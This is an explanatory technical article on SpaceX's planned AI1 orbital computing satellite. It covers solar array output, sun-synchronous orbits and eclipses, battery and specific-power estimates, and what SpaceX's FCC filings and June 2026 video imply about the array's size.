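# SpaceX's AI1 satellite: structure, solar arrays and power budget

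## How a satellite's power budget works

AI1 is a solar-powered satellite designed to run AI computations in orbit. It will send its results to Earth by laser through the Starlink communications satellites, according to SpaceX's web page *Starmind*. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) described AI1 as the first version of a satellite that SpaceX plans to build for a constellation now named Starmind. No AI1 satellite has flown yet. Notebookcheck reported in July 2026 that the first prototypes would launch in early 2027, and on 1 December Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, still described the satellites' computing hardware in the future tense.

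A satellite's solar array converts part of the sunlight it receives into electricity, and power electronics bring that electricity to the voltages the equipment needs. A battery stores some for darkness and surges in demand. The computer uses most of the rest, and a radiator sheds the heat by emitting infrared radiation from its surface. The power budget shows how much electricity the satellite generates, stores and uses, and what it uses it for. A computing satellite's power use is divided between the compute payload, meaning the processors and their supporting electronics, and the bus, which is everything else on board: structure, power supply, cooling, propulsion, pointing and communications.

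### From sunlight to electricity

At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square meter that faces the Sun squarely receives about 1,361 watts. NASA's *Solar Irradiance Science* puts the change over the 11-year solar cycle at about 0.1 percent. Earth's slightly oval path matters more, since it moves the figure by some 3 percent either way in the course of a year. What an array makes of this light follows from a product of simple factors:

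$$P = S \times A \times \eta \times c \times \cos\theta \times (1-h) \times (1-a)$$

Here P is the electrical output in watts, S is the sunlight in watts per square meter, and A is the area of the array. The cells have efficiency η and cover a share c of that area, and θ is the angle between the Sun's direction and a line perpendicular to the panel. The last two terms account for losses from heat (h) and aging (a). Dividing P by A gives the areal power in watts per square meter, which the National Academies' *Technology for Small Spacecraft* calls power density.

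Efficiency depends mainly on the type of cell. NASA's survey of power systems for small spacecraft gives efficiencies of around 20 percent for single-layer silicon cells, which are cheap to make, and 30 to 34 percent for multi-junction cells, which stack several semiconductors that each absorb a different part of the spectrum. The manufacturers' figures in the survey are consistent with the first terms of the formula. For example, a silicon cell from the German company Azur Space has an efficiency of 16.8 percent and an output of 229 watts per square meter, which is 16.8 percent of 1,361.

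Solar cells never cover the whole array, because gaps, frames, hinges and wiring need room. Output also falls with the cosine of the angle by which a panel points away from the Sun, so a panel 10 degrees off loses 1.5 percent of its output, one 30 degrees off loses 13 percent, and one 60 degrees off loses half. Manufacturers normally rate an array at about 28°C, but a panel in steady sunlight runs hotter, which lowers its output. Output also declines with age because of radiation damage, darkening of the glass over the cells, contamination and broken connections. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a feasibility study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes that an array ends its life with 75 to 95 percent of its original output.

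The table applies the formula to one square meter of array, once with silicon cells and once with multi-junction cells. The figures for coverage and the two losses are assumed round numbers.

| Step | Factor | Silicon | Multi-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | | 1,361 W | 1,361 W |
| Cell efficiency | 0.20 or 0.32 | 272 W | 436 W |
| Share of area with cells | 0.90 | 245 W | 392 W |
| Panel square to the Sun | 1.00 | 245 W | 392 W |
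| Loss from heat | 0.90 | 220 W | 353 W |
| Loss from aging | 0.90 | 198 W | 317 W |

The same silicon panel thus produces 245 watts on the test bench, 220 watts in its first week in orbit and 198 watts at the end of its life. To interpret a published figure for array power, one needs to know which of these conditions it refers to.

The electricity then passes through the power electronics, which convert the array's output to steady voltages, switch equipment on and off, and isolate faults. Most of the commercial units in NASA's survey reach peak efficiencies above 90 percent, but they are small, and the largest handles about 7 kilowatts. Turyshev assumes an efficiency of 88 to 95 percent for the whole path from the array to the satellite's regulated supply.

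### Orbit, eclipse and battery

A solar array generates power only in sunlight, and the satellite's orbit determines how much sunlight it gets. In an ordinary low orbit, which takes about 90 minutes, Earth's shadow can cover the satellite for a third of each orbit. This period is called an eclipse.

Designers of computing satellites therefore favor sun-synchronous orbits, which run nearly over the poles. In such an orbit, as ESA's *Types of orbits* (2020) explains, a satellite passes over a given place at the same local time every day. The mechanism is a slow turning of the orbital plane. Around a perfectly round Earth the plane would keep its direction among the stars, and as Earth moved along its yearly path the Sun would shine on that plane from a steadily changing side. But Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge swings the plane around. With the right tilt, the plane makes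 exactly one turn a year and so keeps pace with the Sun. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, a study of how orbital data centers would change the night sky, give the tilt for a circular orbit as

$$i \approx \arccos\left(-\frac{2\,\omega_p}{3\,J_2\,n}\left(\frac{a}{R}\right)^2\right)$$

where ω<sub>p</sub> is the required rate of turning (one revolution a year), J₂ ≈ 0.00108 expresses the size of the bulge, n is the satellite's own angular speed, a is the radius of the orbit (in this formula only) and R that of Earth. At an altitude of 800 km the result is 98.6 degrees, or 8.6 degrees away from a path straight over the poles.

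A sun-synchronous orbit can hold any angle to the Sun. One that crosses the equator at noon and midnight spends much of each orbit in shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit is more useful for a satellite that needs a lot of power. It crosses the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time and so follows the terminator, the line between day and night. The Sun shines on the orbital plane from the side. Boley and colleagues point out that one face of the satellite can also stay in permanent shade, which helps with cooling.

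Boley and colleagues note that even a terminator orbit does not guarantee continuous sunlight, although SpaceX describes the sunlight in sun-synchronous orbit as continuous. A circular orbit of radius r avoids Earth's shadow only while the angle between the Sun's direction and the orbital plane is at least arcsin(R/r), where R is Earth's radius. At an altitude of 800 km, that minimum is about 63 degrees. If Earth's axis were not tilted, a dawn-dusk orbit at that altitude would keep the angle at about 81 degrees all year, which is 90 degrees minus the orbit's 8.6-degree tilt from the poles. But Earth's axis is tilted by 23.4 degrees, which reduces the angle to 58 degrees near one of the two solstices. For roughly ten weeks of the year, the satellite therefore passes through Earth's shadow on every orbit, for at most about 17 minutes out of 101.

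Higher orbits avoid this problem because Earth's shadow covers less of them. The same geometry gives a minimum altitude of about 1,400 km for a perfectly aligned orbital plane. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) sets its lower bound at about 1,600 km and goes no higher, to limit radiation and communication delay.

A satellite that passes through Earth's shadow must either carry a battery or reduce its computer's power use during each eclipse. A battery adds more than its own weight, because the solar array must be larger to recharge it. Suppose a satellite needs a steady 1 kilowatt and spends 30 minutes of each 90-minute orbit in the dark. The battery must deliver 0.5 kilowatt-hours per eclipse. If it returns 90 percent of the energy put into it, recharging takes 0.56 kilowatts throughout the 60 sunlit minutes, in addition to the 1 kilowatt the equipment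 uses. The array must therefore supply 1.56 kilowatts for every kilowatt of steady load, not counting losses in the electronics.

A battery's mass depends on its usable capacity, which is much smaller than its rated capacity. Commercial lithium-ion cells store 150 to 270 watt-hours per kilogram. But a battery in low orbit may go through tens of thousands of cycles, so operators drain it only partway to make it last. Turyshev assumes that they drain it by 30 to 80 percent and that it loses 10 to 30 percent of its capacity with age. If a cell rated at 200 watt-hours per kilogram has kept four-fifths of its capacity and is drained halfway, it supplies 80 watt-hours per kilogram. The half kilowatt-hour in the example then needs about 6 kg of cells. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) covers a harder case, a satellite in geostationary orbit,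 where the longest eclipse lasts 69 minutes, and gives 9.6 to 19.2 tons of battery per megawatt of computing.

### Peak and average load

A computer draws more power when its processors run at full capacity and less when they wait for data or new work. Its peak load is the highest power it draws at any moment. Its average load is the energy it uses over a period divided by the length of that period.

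If a satellite in full sunlight has a computer that alternates between drawing 80 kilowatts for 45 minutes and 40 kilowatts for 45 minutes, its peak compute load is 80 kilowatts and its average is 60. The designers could fit an array that supplies the full 80 kilowatts, but some of its capacity would go unused half the time. Or they could fit an array that supplies a little over 60 kilowatts and a battery that provides the other 20 during each 45-minute peak (15 kilowatt-hours), then recharges when the load drops. In both designs, the wiring and converters that feed the computer must handle the peak. How long a peak lasts matters as much as how high it is. A battery can easily cover a surge of a few seconds, but if a job keeps every processor busy for weeks, the average load equals the peak and only the array can supply it.

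Suppose the designers choose the larger array and it generates 100 kilowatts. The power electronics lose 8 kilowatts and the bus uses 12 for pumps, pointing, thrusters and laser links, which leaves 80 for the computer. Turyshev's overhead factor is the total power that the regulated supply must deliver divided by the power that reaches the computer, which here is 92/80, or 1.15. It is similar to the efficiency ratio that operators of data centers on the ground use. If the designers underestimate this factor, they will make the array, the battery and the radiator too small, since the required size of each grows in proportion to it.

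### Why the electricity ends as heat

Processors do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so the electricity they use becomes heat. The same is true of pumps, converters and most other equipment. A little energy leaves as laser light, radio waves or thruster exhaust, and Turyshev treats the laser light as negligible. At its peak, the invented satellite must therefore get rid of nearly 100 kilowatts of heat, with 80 coming from the computer and the rest from losses in the electronics and the power used by the bus.

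The panel reflects some of the sunlight that its cells don't convert and radiates the rest from its front and back. This unconverted sunlight, well over 1,000 watts per square meter in the silicon example, never enters the computer's cooling system, so it isn't counted in this sum.

A data center on the ground releases its heat into air or water. A satellite has neither around it, so over the long term it can lose heat only by radiation. Coolant carries heat from the chips to radiator panels, which emit it as infrared. A hotter panel emits far more per square meter, but the panels must stay cooler than the chips, which limits how small the radiator can be. SpaceX presents the vacuum as an advantage because a satellite needs no chillers, fans or cooling towers, and says this cuts cooling power by a factor of ten. That may well be right about electricity, but the radiators add area and mass,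 which are more tightly limited on a satellite than on the ground.

### Specific power

Because every kilogram must be launched, engineers rate power equipment by specific power, the power per unit of mass. It is usually measured in watts per kilogram, and one watt per kilogram equals one kilowatt per metric ton.

The definition doesn't specify which power or which mass to use. The mass may be that of the array alone or of the whole satellite, with or without propellant. The power may be the array's output, the computer's peak draw, or its average draw. NASA's survey warns that the "power" reported by solar array makers can be what is available to the payload, the combined peak of array and battery, or an average over one particular orbit.

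Give the invented satellite a total mass of 2,000 kg, of which the array accounts for 800 kg. It then has six specific powers:

| Power counted | Per kg of array | Per kg of whole satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, 100 kW | 125 W/kg | 50 W/kg |
| Peak compute, 80 kW | 100 W/kg | 40 W/kg |
| Average compute, 60 kW | 75 W/kg | 30 W/kg |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest for the same hardware. Dividing compute power by the mass of the array alone is odd, but each of the other four figures is reasonable for some purpose. Generated power per kilogram of array is a fair way to compare two arrays. Compute power per kilogram of the whole satellite is the relevant figure for the cost of launching computing capacity.

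Some published figures cover only the solar panels or arrays, and others cover the whole satellite. The panels and arrays in NASA's product tables range from 18 watts per kilogram, for a small rigid panel, to 140 for a flexible fold-out array, and NASA reports that missions using solar arrays cluster around 30. Turyshev counts the whole satellite's mass in kilograms per kilowatt delivered to the computer at the end of the satellite's life. A one-megawatt design comes to 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, or 17 to 29 watts per kilogram. The invented satellite would need less mass, at 25 kg per kilowatt of peak compute, but only because of the round numbers chosen for it.

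## Large solar arrays and SpaceX's plans before June 2026

Before June 2026, only the International Space Station had flown with more solar power than SpaceX planned to put on a single computing satellite. According to NASA, the station's eight original solar wings generated about 240 kilowatts in direct sunlight when new, from roughly 2,500 square meters. That is 96 watts per square meter. Each wing is 34 meters long and 12 meters wide and weighs about 1,100 kg, so the wings generated 27 watts per kilogram.

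The wings produce little power per square meter because of their cells. They carry 262,400 silicon cells, each 8 cm square, which fill only two-thirds of the area. At an efficiency of about 14 percent, the cells would produce about 128 watts per square meter of wing in bench tests, but heat and other losses reduce the actual output, and aging has reduced it further. According to NASA, by 2021 the eight wings produced up to 160 kilowatts, a third less than at the start, and about half of that went into batteries for the dark part of each orbit.

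Since 2021 astronauts have mounted smaller roll-out arrays in front of the old wings. Each measures about 19 by 6 meters, weighs around 340 kg and produces more than 20 kilowatts from multi-junction cells. That is at least 170 watts per square meter and 59 watts per kilogram, both roughly double the figures for the original wings.

Communications satellites generate much less power. The American operator Viasat rates its ViaSat-3 satellites at over 25 kilowatts each and counts them among the most powerful ever built. They work in geostationary orbit, span 44 meters with eight solar panels on each wing, and weigh about 6,000 kg. That is only about 4 watts per kilogram, because the mass includes the antennas, electronics, propulsion and everything else on board.

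The figures for SpaceX's own Starlink satellites are less firm. The trade site PVTIME, in *SpaceX Unveils 170-Metre Space Solar Arrays* (2026), described 100 kilowatts as ten times the output of a V2 Mini, which SpaceX has launched since 2023. That would put the V2 Mini's output at 10 kilowatts, but PVTIME gave no basis for the ratio. The Mobile Internet Resource Center lists the V2 Mini's mass as 575 kg, and other published figures go up to about 740 kg.

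According to Converge Digest, the V2 Mini's successor, the V3, has about twice the array power, from four stitched blanket segments, each 19 meters long. If the V2 Mini produces 10 kilowatts, the V3 produces about 20. The V3 had not yet flown in June 2026. Starlust's *First pictures of Starlink V3 satellites deployed during SpaceX Starship Flight 13* (2026) dates that flight to 24 July. The Mobile Internet Resource Center gives the V3 a mass of about 1,900 kg, though some estimates are as low as 1,200 kg.

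The table gives powers for new hardware in sunlight where the source specifies a condition. A dash marks a missing or unreliable figure.

| Hardware | Mass counted | Power | Array area | Span or length | Mass | W/m² | W/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station, one original wing | Array only | 30 kW | 310 m² | 34 m | 1,100 kg | 96 | 27 |
| Space station, one roll-out array | Array only | over 20 kW | 115 m² | 19 m | 340 kg | over 170 | over 58 |
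| ViaSat-3 | Whole satellite | over 25 kW | – | 44 m | 6,000 kg | – | over 4 |
| Starlink V2 Mini | Whole satellite | about 10 kW | – | – | 575–740 kg | – | 14–17 |
| Starlink V3 | Whole satellite | about 20 kW | – | four 19 m segments | 1,900 kg | – | about 11 |

The Starlink rows rely on an unexplained ratio from PVTIME, so they indicate only a range. Even so, no whole satellite in the table comes near 20 watts per kilogram. A computing satellite should produce more power per kilogram than a communications satellite because it needs no large radio antennas, but it has to carry processors and a much larger radiator.

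### Panels, blankets and cells

Engineers build large arrays in two ways. The first uses rigid panels, each a sandwich, usually an aluminum honeycomb between thin sheets of carbon fiber, with cells glued to one face. Hinges join several panels into a wing that folds flat against the satellite for launch. The panels hold their shape and unfold reliably, but each is a few centimeters thick, so a very large array makes a bulky stack, and much of its mass is in the sandwich rather than the cells.

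A flexible blanket replaces the board with a thin plastic film or mesh. Since a film has no stiffness, a mast or a pair of booms must stretch it once the satellite is in orbit. The station's original wings are blankets that fold up like an accordion, and a mast between the two halves of each wing pulls them open. The newer arrays roll up around a spool, and two springy composite booms uncurl to push them out. Both generations are flexible, and the newer one improves on the original largely through better cells and lighter supports.

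Blankets can snag or tear. In 2007 one of the station's original wings ripped while the crew was unfolding it, and an astronaut had to stitch it together on a spacewalk. A crewless satellite has no such remedy. Long wings also sway. For a uniform beam fixed at one end, the lowest frequency of vibration is

$$f \approx \frac{0.56}{L^2}\sqrt{\frac{EI}{\mu}}$$

where L is its length, EI its bending stiffness and μ its mass per meter. A wing four times as long with the same cross-section sways sixteen times as slowly. If a 20-meter wing takes two seconds per swing, an 80-meter wing takes 32, and the satellite's pointing system has to turn the craft without setting off that motion. Designers can stiffen the booms, at a cost in mass, or make the wings shorter and wider.

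The choice of cell is mainly a trade-off between area and price. Multi-junction cells are more efficient than silicon cells, so they need less area for the same power. They also lose less output when hot and generally withstand radiation better. But manufacturers grow them layer by layer on expensive crystal wafers and in small numbers, while silicon cells benefit from the huge industry that supplies solar farms. Multi-junction cells are usually estimated to cost at least a hundred times as much per watt.

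An array that must deliver 100 kilowatts in its first week in orbit needs 455 square meters of silicon cells or 283 of multi-junction cells, based on the outputs worked out earlier for warm, new panels (220 watts per square meter for silicon and 353 for multi-junction). If a square meter of blanket and its supports weighs 1.5 kg, and cells cost $1 per watt for silicon and $100 for multi-junction, the silicon array is about 260 kg heavier and $9.9 million cheaper. Multi-junction cells then pay for themselves only if saving a kilogram is worth more than about $38,000, several times what SpaceX charges small customers per kilogram on its Falcon 9 rocket. The prices are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a wide margin to reverse the result for a company that builds satellites by the thousand. An operator with one heavy satellite bound for geostationary orbit, where each kilogram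 costs more to deliver and the craft must last 15 years, can reasonably choose multi-junction cells.

SpaceX already uses flexible arrays on its Starlink satellites. In a letter to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, SpaceX (2026) described these arrays as mostly lightweight, flexible thin-film material and its backing. It did not name the semiconductor. In the solar industry, "thin-film" normally means a semiconductor layer deposited on a backing rather than a sliced wafer, but SpaceX may have meant only that the blanket is thin.

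### The application for a million satellites

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 for permission to launch and operate up to one million computing satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which opened the application to public comment five days later, lists sun-synchronous orbits and orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, at altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km. SpaceX explained in *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, an attachment to the application, that it chose the orbits to maximize the time the satellites can generate solar power and to meet changing demand for computing. It also planned different hardware versions for different orbits.

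The application did not commit SpaceX to a timetable. FCC rules normally require an operator to deploy half of a constellation within six years and all of it within nine, and to post a bond that grows from $1 million to $5 million. In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX asked to be exempt from both requirements. It argued that its satellites would communicate mainly by laser and use radio only as a backup, on terms that would not keep competitors out of the band.

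SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), dated 16 March, contains a sample layout of 998,240 satellites between 686 and 1,002 km, split almost evenly between the two kinds of orbit. In its letter of 29 May, while the application was still pending, SpaceX added two groups between 550 and 585 km and planned to start with them. The six groups' maximums add up to nearly 1.2 million satellites, above the overall limit of one million, so SpaceX could not fill them all.

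The two kinds of orbit place very different demands on the power system. A satellite at 550 km in a 30-degree orbit passes through Earth's shadow on every revolution, all year, because the Sun is never far enough from the orbital plane for the satellite to avoid it. Each 96-minute revolution includes about 26 to 36 minutes of darkness. To run a 100-kilowatt load through the longest eclipses, the satellite would need an array of about 166 kilowatts and a battery that can deliver 59 kilowatt-hours. At the 80 usable watt-hours per kilogram derived earlier, the battery cells alone would weigh about 740 kg.

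Sun-synchronous satellites can spend much less time in Earth's shadow. If those in the low group follow dawn-dusk orbits, they enter the shadow only in a season around one solstice, for at most 21 minutes per orbit at 575 km. Running at full load through the shadow would still take about 440 kg of battery cells, so the designers might prefer to slow the computer down for those minutes. SpaceX's tables don't list local times for the orbital planes, and a sun-synchronous orbit that isn't close to dawn-dusk would need a larger battery.

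An array that faces the Sun also meets less drag in a dawn-dusk orbit, because it travels nearly edge-on through the thin upper atmosphere. In a 30-degree orbit, an array that follows the Sun turns broadside to the direction of travel for part of each revolution, and the thrusters must make up for the lost speed.

### A target of 100 kilowatts per ton

The January application contained few technical details and left out the size of the satellites, according to SpaceNews' *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites*. Notebookcheck quotes the company as saying in the application that launching a million metric tons of satellites a year, each ton providing 100 kilowatts of compute power, would add 100 gigawatts of AI capacity annually. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, repeated the calculation in a 2 February company update, which MeriTalk's *FCC weighs SpaceX proposal for orbital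 data centers* quotes.

A million tons at 100 kilowatts per ton does come to 100 gigawatts. Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquies xAI* reproduces a passage from the update that describes Starship, the company's largest rocket, carrying 200 tons per flight and launching every hour. At that payload, delivering a million tons a year would take 5,000 flights, or almost 14 a day.

The target of 100 kilowatts per ton, or 100 watts per kilogram, is a strict measure because it counts only compute power but includes the mass of the whole satellite. The V2 Mini generates perhaps 14 to 17 watts per kilogram in total, and the space station's roll-out arrays generate about 59 when only the mass of the arrays is counted. Turyshev's one-megawatt design comes to between 17 and 29.

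A one-ton satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing would need solar arrays that produce far more power per kilogram than any in NASA's survey. At the survey's best figure, 140 watts per kilogram, a 100-kilowatt array would weigh 714 kg. That would leave 286 kg for the processors, radiator, coolant, structure, thrusters, propellant, lasers and battery, and the array would need extra capacity to power everything except the processors. SpaceX would therefore probably need arrays that produce several hundred watts per kilogram. The figure of 100 kilowatts per ton was used in January and February as a premise for a calculation about launch tonnage. No public design supported it, and it is best read as a long-term goal.

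### The AI Sat Mini

On 21 March 2026 in Austin, Texas, Musk showed a slide of a satellite to go with the plan. He was there for the announcement of Terafab, a chip-making project of SpaceX, the carmaker Tesla and the AI company xAI. SpaceNews reported that the slide showed an "AI Sat Mini" beside a Starship V3, and that Musk said the drawing was to scale. The rocket is 124 meters tall, which would make the satellite more than 170 meters long. Large solar arrays make up most of the satellite. A radiator of about 100 square meters, which Musk called a small fraction of the size of the arrays, carries off the heat.

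Fortune (2026) reported a capacity of 100 kilowatts and Musk's expectation that later satellites would reach the megawatt range, which explains the word "mini". It is less clear what the 100 kilowatts measure. SpaceNews described them as power for the AI processors, while PVTIME described a 100-kilowatt power system, enough for about 100 of Nvidia's H200 processors. If the processors alone receive 100 kilowatts, the arrays have to generate more. In the invented satellite used earlier to explain the power budget, 80 of every 100 kilowatts generated reached the computer. With the same losses, supplying the processors with 100 kilowatts would take a 125-kilowatt array.

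Neither report gives the array's area, but it can be estimated from the length and power. At 220 watts per square meter, generating 100 kilowatts takes 455 square meters of array. If the array is 170 meters long, it would be less than 3 meters wide. Long, narrow wings suit blankets that unroll or unfold in one direction, but they are also the most prone to slow swaying. The drawing was a concept slide, and Musk gave no schedule for building or launching the satellite.

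He did say computing in orbit would become cheaper than computing on the ground within two to three years. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), a specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said a 100-megawatt data center in space was feasible, "but not next year and certainly not in three years". The specialist was describing one very large facility. SpaceX would reach the same total with a thousand AI Sat Minis, which avoids assembling a giant structure in orbit but requires building a thousand sets of arrays, radiators and thrusters.

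### Three tons and 800 square meters

The letter of 29 May gives the first figure in the public record for the mass of one of these satellites. To calculate the risk of collisions below 600 km, SpaceX assumed a satellite with a mass of 3,000 kg and a total area of 800 square meters. The bus and radiator take up 100 square meters, which leaves 700 for the solar arrays.

The company also listed an area-to-mass ratio of 0.1333 square meters per kilogram. For a mass of 3,000 kg, that gives 400 square meters, half the total of 800. A thin, flat plate tumbling at random presents, on average, half the area of one face to the oncoming air, so the 800 square meters is probably the area of one side of the satellite. If it included both sides, only about 350 square meters of array would face the Sun.

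A satellite with so much surface area for its mass slows down quickly once its thrusters stop. SpaceX calculated that a dead satellite would fall out of orbit in 1.2 years from 550 km and in 1.9 years from 585 km. Its collision analysis counted only the denser bus. SpaceX left out the arrays because, it said, its impact tests on Starlink arrays had produced very little debris.

SpaceX did not state this satellite's power. If it was the 100-kilowatt AI Sat Mini, its 700 square meters of arrays would produce 143 watts per square meter, well below what ordinary silicon cells should manage, and the whole craft would generate 33 watts per kilogram. At 220 watts per square meter, the same arrays would generate about 154 kilowatts, or 51 watts per kilogram. The higher output is more plausible for silicon cells and suggests that by late May SpaceX had moved to a more powerful design than the one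 on Musk's slide. Even at 154 kilowatts, the satellite would generate only about half as much power per ton as the January target required for computing alone.

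## June 2026: the structure and the solar arrays

SpaceX published AI1's name, dimensions and power on 8 June 2026, ten days after its letter to the FCC. In a 30-minute video it posted on X, Musk and Ian Dahl discussed the satellite with a company host. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) identifies Dahl as director of satellite engineering. The video was also part of a sales pitch, as SpaceX was to price its shares three days later at a target valuation near $1.75 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*.

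The design was not final. The Singju Post's transcript (2026) has Musk calling it "kind of a draft version of the version 1", while *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026) attributes the same words to Dahl. In both transcripts, SpaceX presents the array's output per square meter as an assumption, so it is a design figure rather than a measurement.

### Layout

AI1 has three main parts: a central compute module, large solar arrays that unfold in orbit, and an unfolding radiator with liquid coolant, according to the SpaceX specifications listed in *SpaceX AI Constellation*, a forum post by ORAC (2026). Musk said everything except the arrays and the radiator was small by comparison.

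The compute module holds about as many processors as one server rack in a data center on the ground, and SpaceX says it can accept modules from any chip supplier. The solar array forms two wings, one on each side. *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space* (Howell, 2026) reproduces two of SpaceX's renderings. One shows a small rectangular body between two very long wings, and the other a T-shaped satellite. The wings presumably form the crossbar and the radiator the stem.

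AI1 is 20 meters tall and 70 meters from wingtip to wingtip when unfolded. Tom's Hardware compared the wingspan with that of a Boeing 747-8, which is 68.4 meters.

It isn't clear in which direction SpaceX measures the height. According to Musk, the radiator stands edge-on to the Sun and emits heat from both faces. Since the array has to face the Sun, the radiator must stand at a right angle to it, like a fin. The fin could extend below the array, in which case the 20 meters include the depth of the wings. It could also extend backward, away from the Sun, and then the 20 meters would say nothing about the wings. (Depth here means the shorter side of the array.)

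The specifications and SpaceX's Starmind page both omit that depth, the type of solar cell, the number of segments in each wing, the battery, the thrusters and the size of the folded satellite.

### The area of the array

SpaceX didn't publish the array's area either, but it follows from two figures in the specifications, a total of 150 kilowatts and an areal power of 250 watts per square meter:

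$$A = \frac{150{,}000\ \text{W}}{250\ \text{W/m}^2} = 600\ \text{m}^2$$

This is nearly the area of two of the space station's eight original wings, and 2.7 times the area of the antenna on BlueBird 6, a satellite of the American company AST SpaceMobile. Scientific American's *The largest-ever satellite of its kind just unfurled its wings* described that 223-square-meter antenna as the largest commercial communications array ever deployed in low orbit.

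If solar cells filled the whole 70-meter span, the array would be 8.6 meters deep on average. But the body takes up some of the span, and the wings may begin farther out. The wings would have to be 10 meters deep if the central 10 meters had no cells, and 12 meters deep if the central 20 meters had none. A reader commenting under the Tom's Hardware article suggests two wings of roughly 25 by 12 meters, which fits the published figures. That would leave a 20-meter gap, which seems wide for a body that holds one rack, so a depth of 9 or 10 meters is more likely.

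The array's area is smaller than the span multiplied by the height. A rectangle of 70 by 20 meters covers 1,400 square meters, and the array would fill only 43 percent of it. Solar cells covering the whole rectangle would generate 350 kilowatts.

### What 250 watts per square meter requires

An array that turns 1,361 watts of sunlight into 250 watts of electricity is 18.4 percent efficient overall, and its cells must be more efficient than that.

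The table shows the cell efficiency required for each condition the 250-watt figure could refer to. As in the earlier example, cells cover 90 percent of the area, and heat and aging each reduce output by 10 percent. The last column gives the same silicon cell's rating on the ground. Silicon is about a tenth less efficient in space because it converts the extra ultraviolet and infrared light above the atmosphere poorly.

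| Condition of the array | Cell efficiency in space | Equivalent rating on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| New, at test temperature | 20.4% | about 23% |
| New, warm in orbit | 22.7% | about 25% |
| Aged, warm in orbit | 25.2% | about 28% |

Good mass-produced cells for solar farms have ratings of about 25 percent, so a new silicon array could deliver 250 watts per square meter in orbit. To still deliver that much after aging, the array would need cells rated close to silicon's theoretical limit of about 29 percent. If the cells were packed more tightly, covering 95 percent of the area, they would need a rating of 26 to 27 percent, which only the best commercial cells reach.

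The assumed loss of output from heat is reasonable, perhaps slightly high. A thin panel would settle at about 44°C if it absorbed 90 percent of the sunlight, turned 250 watts per square meter into electricity and radiated the rest from both faces with an emissivity of 0.85 (a perfect emitter has 1). Infrared radiation from Earth would raise that to a little over 50°C. Silicon cells lose 0.3 to 0.4 percent of their output per degree, so at 50°C they produce 7 to 9 percent less than at the usual test temperature of 28°C.

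Solar panels that have flown suggest that the assumed losses may be too low overall. Yates (2023) gives specifications for the panels on WorldView Legion, a group of imaging satellites built by Maxar. Each panel measures 2.40 by 2.65 meters and delivers 1,651 watts after ten and a half years, or 260 watts per square meter. Its multi-junction cells start with an efficiency of 32 percent, so the aged panel produces only 60 percent of what bare new cells of the same total area would, whereas the three losses in the table would leave 73 percent. If AI1's array kept only 60 percent, its cells would need to be 31 percent efficient in space to deliver 250 watts per square meter when old, which no ordinary silicon cell can achieve.

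The figure therefore most likely describes a new array with silicon cells. SpaceX could also reach it with aged multi-junction cells, but at the $100 per watt assumed earlier, these would cost $15 million per satellite, compared with $150,000 for silicon. That cost is hard to reconcile with plans for thousands of satellites a year.

The May letter listed 700 square meters of arrays, a sixth more than the 600 calculated here. If both documents describe the same satellite, its arrays produce only 214 watts per square meter, close to the 220 estimated earlier for warm new silicon. The figure of 250 watts per square meter might then refer to the area of the cells alone, while frames, gaps and wiring take up the other 100 square meters. But SpaceX may also have changed the design or chosen a cautious figure for its collision analysis.

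The power budget depends on whether the 150-kilowatt rating applies to the array when it is new or at the end of its life. A news article reposted by the blogger paserbyp gives the satellites' design life as five years, citing an FCC filing. If the array loses 10 percent of its output over that time, it would drop from 150 kilowatts to 135. To still produce 150 kilowatts at the end, it would have to produce about 167 when new.

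Musk expected later arrays to exceed 250 watts per square meter.

### A shorter and wider satellite

AI1 provides 50 percent more power than March's 100-kilowatt AI Sat Mini and is about 40 percent as long. It supplies 2.1 kilowatts per meter of span, compared with 0.6 for the AI Sat Mini.

Better cells can't explain a difference that large. Even at 250 watts per square meter, the March satellite would have needed a 400-square-meter array, about 2.4 meters deep along the satellite's full length. AI1's array is 1.5 times as large and more than three times as deep. SpaceX hasn't explained the change, but the mechanics of long wings are a plausible reason.

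Longer wings sway more slowly. If a 20-meter wing takes two seconds per swing, as in the earlier example, a wing with the same cross-section would take about 6 seconds at 35 meters (half of AI1's span) and about 36 seconds at 85 meters (half the length of the March design).

But AI1's wings don't have the same cross-section. Their blanket is three and a half times as wide, so it weighs about three and a half times as much per meter of wing. If the booms that support it were no stiffer, each swing would take about 11 seconds instead of 6. That is still less than a third of the long wing's time, and wider wings leave room for stronger booms set farther apart.

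The blanket itself also has to stay taut. If it is held at both ends, its lowest frequency is

$$f = \frac{1}{2L}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\sigma}}$$

where L is the length, T the tension per meter of width and σ the mass per square meter. For a 35-meter blanket that weighs 1 kg per square meter to vibrate no more slowly than once every 10 seconds, the tension must be 49 newtons per meter. Across a width of 8.6 meters this adds up to about 420 newtons, roughly the weight of a 43-kg object on Earth.

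The booms must resist that pull without buckling. The load a slender boom can bear falls with the square of its length, while the tension needed for a given frequency rises with the square. An 85-meter wing would therefore need nearly six times the tension per meter of width, and its booms could bear only a sixth of the load. Its narrower blanket would offset part of this, but shortening the wings makes the structure easier to build.

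### Folding the array for launch

SpaceX says it needs Starship to launch AI1 because launching many heavy satellites requires a fully reusable rocket with a large payload. Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* attributes the need to the wingspan, but a launch is limited by the satellite's mass and folded size. The space station's 34-meter wings went up in the Space Shuttle, whose cargo bay was less than 5 meters wide.

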